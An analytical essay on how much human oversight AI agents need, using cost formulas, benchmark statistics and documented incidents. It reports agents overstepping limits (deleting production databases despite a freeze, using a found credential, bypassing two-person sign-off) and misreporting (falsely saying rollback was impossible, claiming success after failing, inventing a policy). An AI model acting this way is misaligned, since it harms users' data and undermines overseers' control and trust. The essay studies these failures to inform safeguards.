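To decide how closely to supervise an agent, a company needs to know how often the agent succeeds at the work in question, how much harm an unnoticed failure would do, how much checking would cost, and which failures checking would catch. It can make this decision without knowing whether a person would do the work better.

### When a check pays for itself

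Suppose an agent completes a task correctly with probability p, and an unnoticed failure costs L. A check costs v each time and catches a share d of the failures. On average the check saves (1 − p) × d × L, so it pays when

(1 − p) × d × L > v

Take a refund on which an unnoticed mistake costs $50, and a reviewer who spends $1 of working time on each refund and catches 80% of the mistakes. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2.00 and is worth doing. At 98%, it saves only $0.80 and isn't. The break-even point is 97.5%, and it moves a long way as the loss changes:

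| Loss from an unnoticed failure | A $1 check that catches 80% pays below a success rate of |
|---|---|
| $5 | 75% |
| $50 | 97.5% |
| $500 | 99.75% |
| $50,000 | 99.9975% |

The formula assumes that a failure costs nothing once someone has caught it. If an employee must then redo the job at a cost of $10, each caught failure saves $40 instead of $50, and the break-even point for the refund falls to about 96.9%.

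It also treats d as fixed, although reviewers may look less closely as the agent improves and they find fewer mistakes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented failures of systems ranging from chatbots to coding agents, cites older research on automation in which people who were meant to scrutinize a machine's recommendations came to accept them without doing so. If the reviewer's catch rate dropped from 80% to 40%, checking the 95% agent would only break even.

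### Why an average score can't settle the question

An agent with a 98% success rate fails 20 times in 1,000 attempts. If 19 of those failures cost $50 and one costs $5,000, the expected loss is $5.95 per attempt, compared with $1.00 if they all cost $50. The $1 check that wasn't worth doing would now save $4.76, provided it catches the severe failure as often as the others. An agent that succeeds only 95% of the time but never loses more than $50 per failure would have an expected loss of at most $2.50 per attempt, so without checks it would cost less than the first agent.

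A benchmark is unlikely to reveal the difference. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has about an 11% chance of appearing in a single run of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. If it did appear, the agent would get a zero, the same score as for leaving out a tracking number. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts at tasks that resemble the real work, without such a failure.

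Rabanser and colleagues found that agents rarely committed serious rule violations on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### An answer, a refund and a deletion

Some answers are easy to verify. If an agent reports a shop's opening hours and links to the page, the user can check them in seconds before acting on them. If a check costs ten cents and catches 95% of mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs $50, checking saves money until the agent is right 99.8% of the time. When answers are this easy to check, even an agent that is right only 70% of the time can save work. Code has a similar advantage. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents as a rare case where compiling the program and running its tests gives quick feedback.

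But somebody has to check the agents' work. Wang and colleagues describe a report that the consultancy Deloitte produced using AI, for which an Australian government department paid A$440,000. It contained invented academic references, which an academic outside the firm found only after publication. Tests can miss errors too. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught the error, and it reached more than 170 applications.

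A refund takes effect immediately, but the company can usually correct it the next day, so it can review a sample instead of every case. Reviewing one refund in ten will miss most isolated mistakes but will soon catch a repeated one. If the agent misreads a rule for every customer with a certain kind of order, the reviewer has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the first 20 refunds affected.

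Customers provide a second check, but they are more likely to complain about receiving too little than too much. The company can also limit the loss by having a supervisor review refunds above a set amount. Rabanser and colleagues use $500 as an example.

A review after a permanent deletion can't recover the data. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong data once in 1,000 deletions and each mistake costs $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per deletion. An approval step that costs $1 per deletion and catches 80% of the mistakes reduces the expected loss to $10. Delaying the deletion can reduce it further. If the data stay recoverable for two days, someone notices 99% of the mistakes in that time, and restoring the data costs $100, the expected loss falls to about 60 cents. Adding the approval step would then save less than the $1 it costs.

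### What happened in the documented deletions

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, despite a freeze on changes to the project. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025). The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

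Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these safeguards requires the model to make fewer mistakes.

A similar deletion in April 2026 hit PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. A coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment. It found a token (a stored credential) on the developer's machine and used it to delete the company's production storage at the cloud provider Railway in about nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

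Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains why one call could do so much damage. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API carried them out at once. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, also put more weight on the missing confirmation and the broad token than on the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

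Wang and colleagues' study, like early reports, treats the backups as destroyed along with the database. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only appeared to be gone, and that Railway recovered all the customer's data. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) the same 48-hour window for deletions made through the programming interface.

Such accidents still happen with stronger models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised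 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

These cases show that capable agents can cause severe losses, but they don't provide a failure rate, because nobody has counted the deletions that agents carried out correctly. More agents are also in use now, so accidents could increase even if each agent had become safer. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the counts in their own collection as rates. They did find that in 54 of the 60 incidents where people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, the system was acting largely on its own.

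### Confirmation, handover and limited permissions

The freeze on Lemkin's project didn't stop Replit's agent from running the commands. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent may fail to follow a prohibition in a prompt, just as it may fail to follow any other instruction. A rule is more reliable when the harness or the service enforces it, because the agent then can't complete the forbidden action by itself.

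Confirmation means that the harness pauses before certain tool calls, shows the user what is about to happen and waits for approval. If an agent makes 125 tool calls and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends about 21 minutes approving. Most of those approvals protect against very little. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million tool calls by customers' agents and classed 0.8% of them, or about one in 125, as irreversible. At that rate, asking only before irreversible calls would reduce the 21 minutes to about ten seconds.

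The saving depends on a correct list of irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions, but did not see everything its customers' software does afterwards. A list can also miss another way to get the same result, just as Railway protected deletions made on its dashboard but not those made through its programming interface.

Approval rules can also fail when an agent inherits a person's access. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it a bug, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off for production changes. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours, according to Wang and colleagues.

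Handing a case to a person works only if the agent picks the right cases and somebody is there to take them. The company pays for staff who may have no cases to handle, and the customer may have to explain the problem again. In two of the systems Pan and colleagues studied, a model scores its confidence in each response, and experts receive the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The random sample is important because an agent may be confident and wrong, and agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures has not improved on every benchmark.

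People also need a way to take back control. When an OpenClaw agent began deleting messages from the inbox of a director of alignment at Meta, she couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. A stop button has to shut down the harness directly, because a message to the agent may have no effect.

Limited permissions prevent some mistakes even when no one is watching. One company in Pan and colleagues' study lets its agent investigate system failures and write reports, but not change the production system, so an engineer still has to make every repair. Another gives the agent the same access as its user, which is simple to manage but offers little protection if, as with Kiro, the user's access is too broad. Narrow permissions also take effort to set up. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way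 to create a Railway token produced one with more access than the work needed.

### How companies use agents now

Pan and colleagues collected survey responses on 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with rigorous automated tests.

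People also did most of the evaluation. Of the 31 survey respondents who answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on human judgement. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark of their own and instead used user feedback, version comparisons and monitoring. These figures come partly from the researchers' professional networks and concern older models, but they help explain how agents with uneven reliability reached production, where most did short, bounded work with a person on hand.

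Later surveys describe similar caution. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated the most advanced production use at 12 companies on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, placing seven companies at level 1, four at level 2 and one at level 3. At level 2, agents did jobs such as code review and fault analysis, where people or tests could check the output before anyone relied on it. A 2026 survey by the software company Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises, where about half of agent projects are still trials.

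None of this shows whether so much checking is necessary. A company might check 69% of decisions because it keeps finding mistakes, or because no one has yet been willing to stop.

The evidence is thinner for customer service, the work that τ-bench simulates. External customers were the main users of 40% of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey, and the interviewed teams described especially tight controls on such agents, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps. But neither Pan and colleagues nor Anthropic measured how often a service agent issues a wrong refund or changes the wrong booking, so a company can't get p in the cost formula from their work.

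Published incidents show that L can be larger than the sum in dispute. When Cursor's support agent blamed a login fault on a policy that didn't exist, customers complained publicly and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages. In both cases the harm came from a false statement, which an end-state check of the company's records would not detect.

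### Should autonomy wait for evidence?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents' reliability lags behind their capability, and that a company should set minimum standards for each use before it lets an agent work unattended. They say an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but would be unacceptable if its actions were final.

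If they are right, serious accidents should continue with newer models wherever companies remove the checks, and average scores should predict poorly where those accidents happen. The deletions of 2026 fit this prediction, as do the many agents that report success after failing. So does Li and colleagues' finding that many failed attempts at business tasks end normally after a valid change to the data, which makes the failure easy to miss. The evidence against the prediction is that the gap between accuracy and reliability in the Princeton study partly results from how the scores are calculated, and that some of the newest models repeat their successes far more often than their predecessors did.

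Anthropic, by contrast, interprets its own data as showing a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that the stretches had been limited partly by how much users trusted the agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

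On this view, people who grant agents more freedom should get more work done without more serious failures. Experienced users of Claude Code do grant more freedom, letting it run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed.

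That is good evidence that approving every step is wasteful in programming, where the user is often an expert and can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It is much weaker evidence for other work. Models improved between August and December, so staff may have stepped in less because the agent was better, not because they had been too cautious before. The long stretches are also the top 0.1%, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic sells the product, and its study measured how people supervise agents but not the losses when supervision fails. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which is too fast for someone watching the agent to interrupt.

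People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. It points out that approving each action becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Reducing supervision may be a sensible response to the effort of checking, but it means agents get the least oversight on the tasks they are most likely to fail.

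Wide use of agents as assistants is consistent with both readings, and the case for wider use is strong where their work is quick and easy to check. Some work is harder to check. One team in Pan and colleagues' study uses an agent to prepare requests for insurance approval, and learns of some mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Epoch AI's staff had to read an agent's research carefully to judge it.

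The readings lead to different conclusions about irreversible actions that nobody reviews. The most useful figure here would be the rate of serious failures per irreversible action, but neither Anthropic nor Rabanser and colleagues report it. A company can estimate this rate for its own work by having the agent propose each action and an employee decide whether to approve it. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team that already works this way, with engineers carrying out the agent's recommendations. If employees examined 3,000 proposed deletions and found no wrong one, the company could be fairly confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000, as long as the model, the tools and the work stayed the same.

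### Failure rates in aviation and industry

Safety engineers have long set limits of this kind. Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In the process industries, the standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels according to how much harm a failure could do. For a protective system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the strictest level allows a dangerous failure between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. (Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as below one in 100,000, which is the edge of that range.)

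Comparing agents' success rates directly with those limits is misleading. An agent with a 98% success rate fails 200 times as often as the looser limit allows, but the industrial limit counts only dangerous failures, while most failed agent tasks do little harm, and the aviation limit is measured per flight hour, not per task. Rabanser and colleagues add that the standards depend on conditions agents mostly lack, including an agreed definition of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions. An agent that browses the web, for example, may face almost any demand.

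The practice of allowing serious failures less often than minor ones does carry over. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of ten cents per action from each kind of failure. It can tolerate a $50 mistake once in 500 actions, but a $50,000 mistake only once in 500,000. Demonstrating the lower rate by testing alone would take about 1.5 million actions without a $50,000 mistake.

Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale, since showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. Certification therefore also depends on how engineers design and analyse the system, and on backups that are unlikely to fail together. A second agent running the same model may not be a reliable backup, because it could misread the same record in the same way.

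The strict limits matter most when an agent's action can't be undone, the possible harm is grave and the job is narrow enough for someone to define and count the failures. Anthropic's sample included tool calls for moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory, although some of the riskier calls may have been simulations. For work like that, an engineer would normally add a separate, simple device that blocks the dangerous movement whatever the controller commands. Railway's 48-hour delay protects data in a similar way, however often the agent makes a mistake, as long as someone notices in time.
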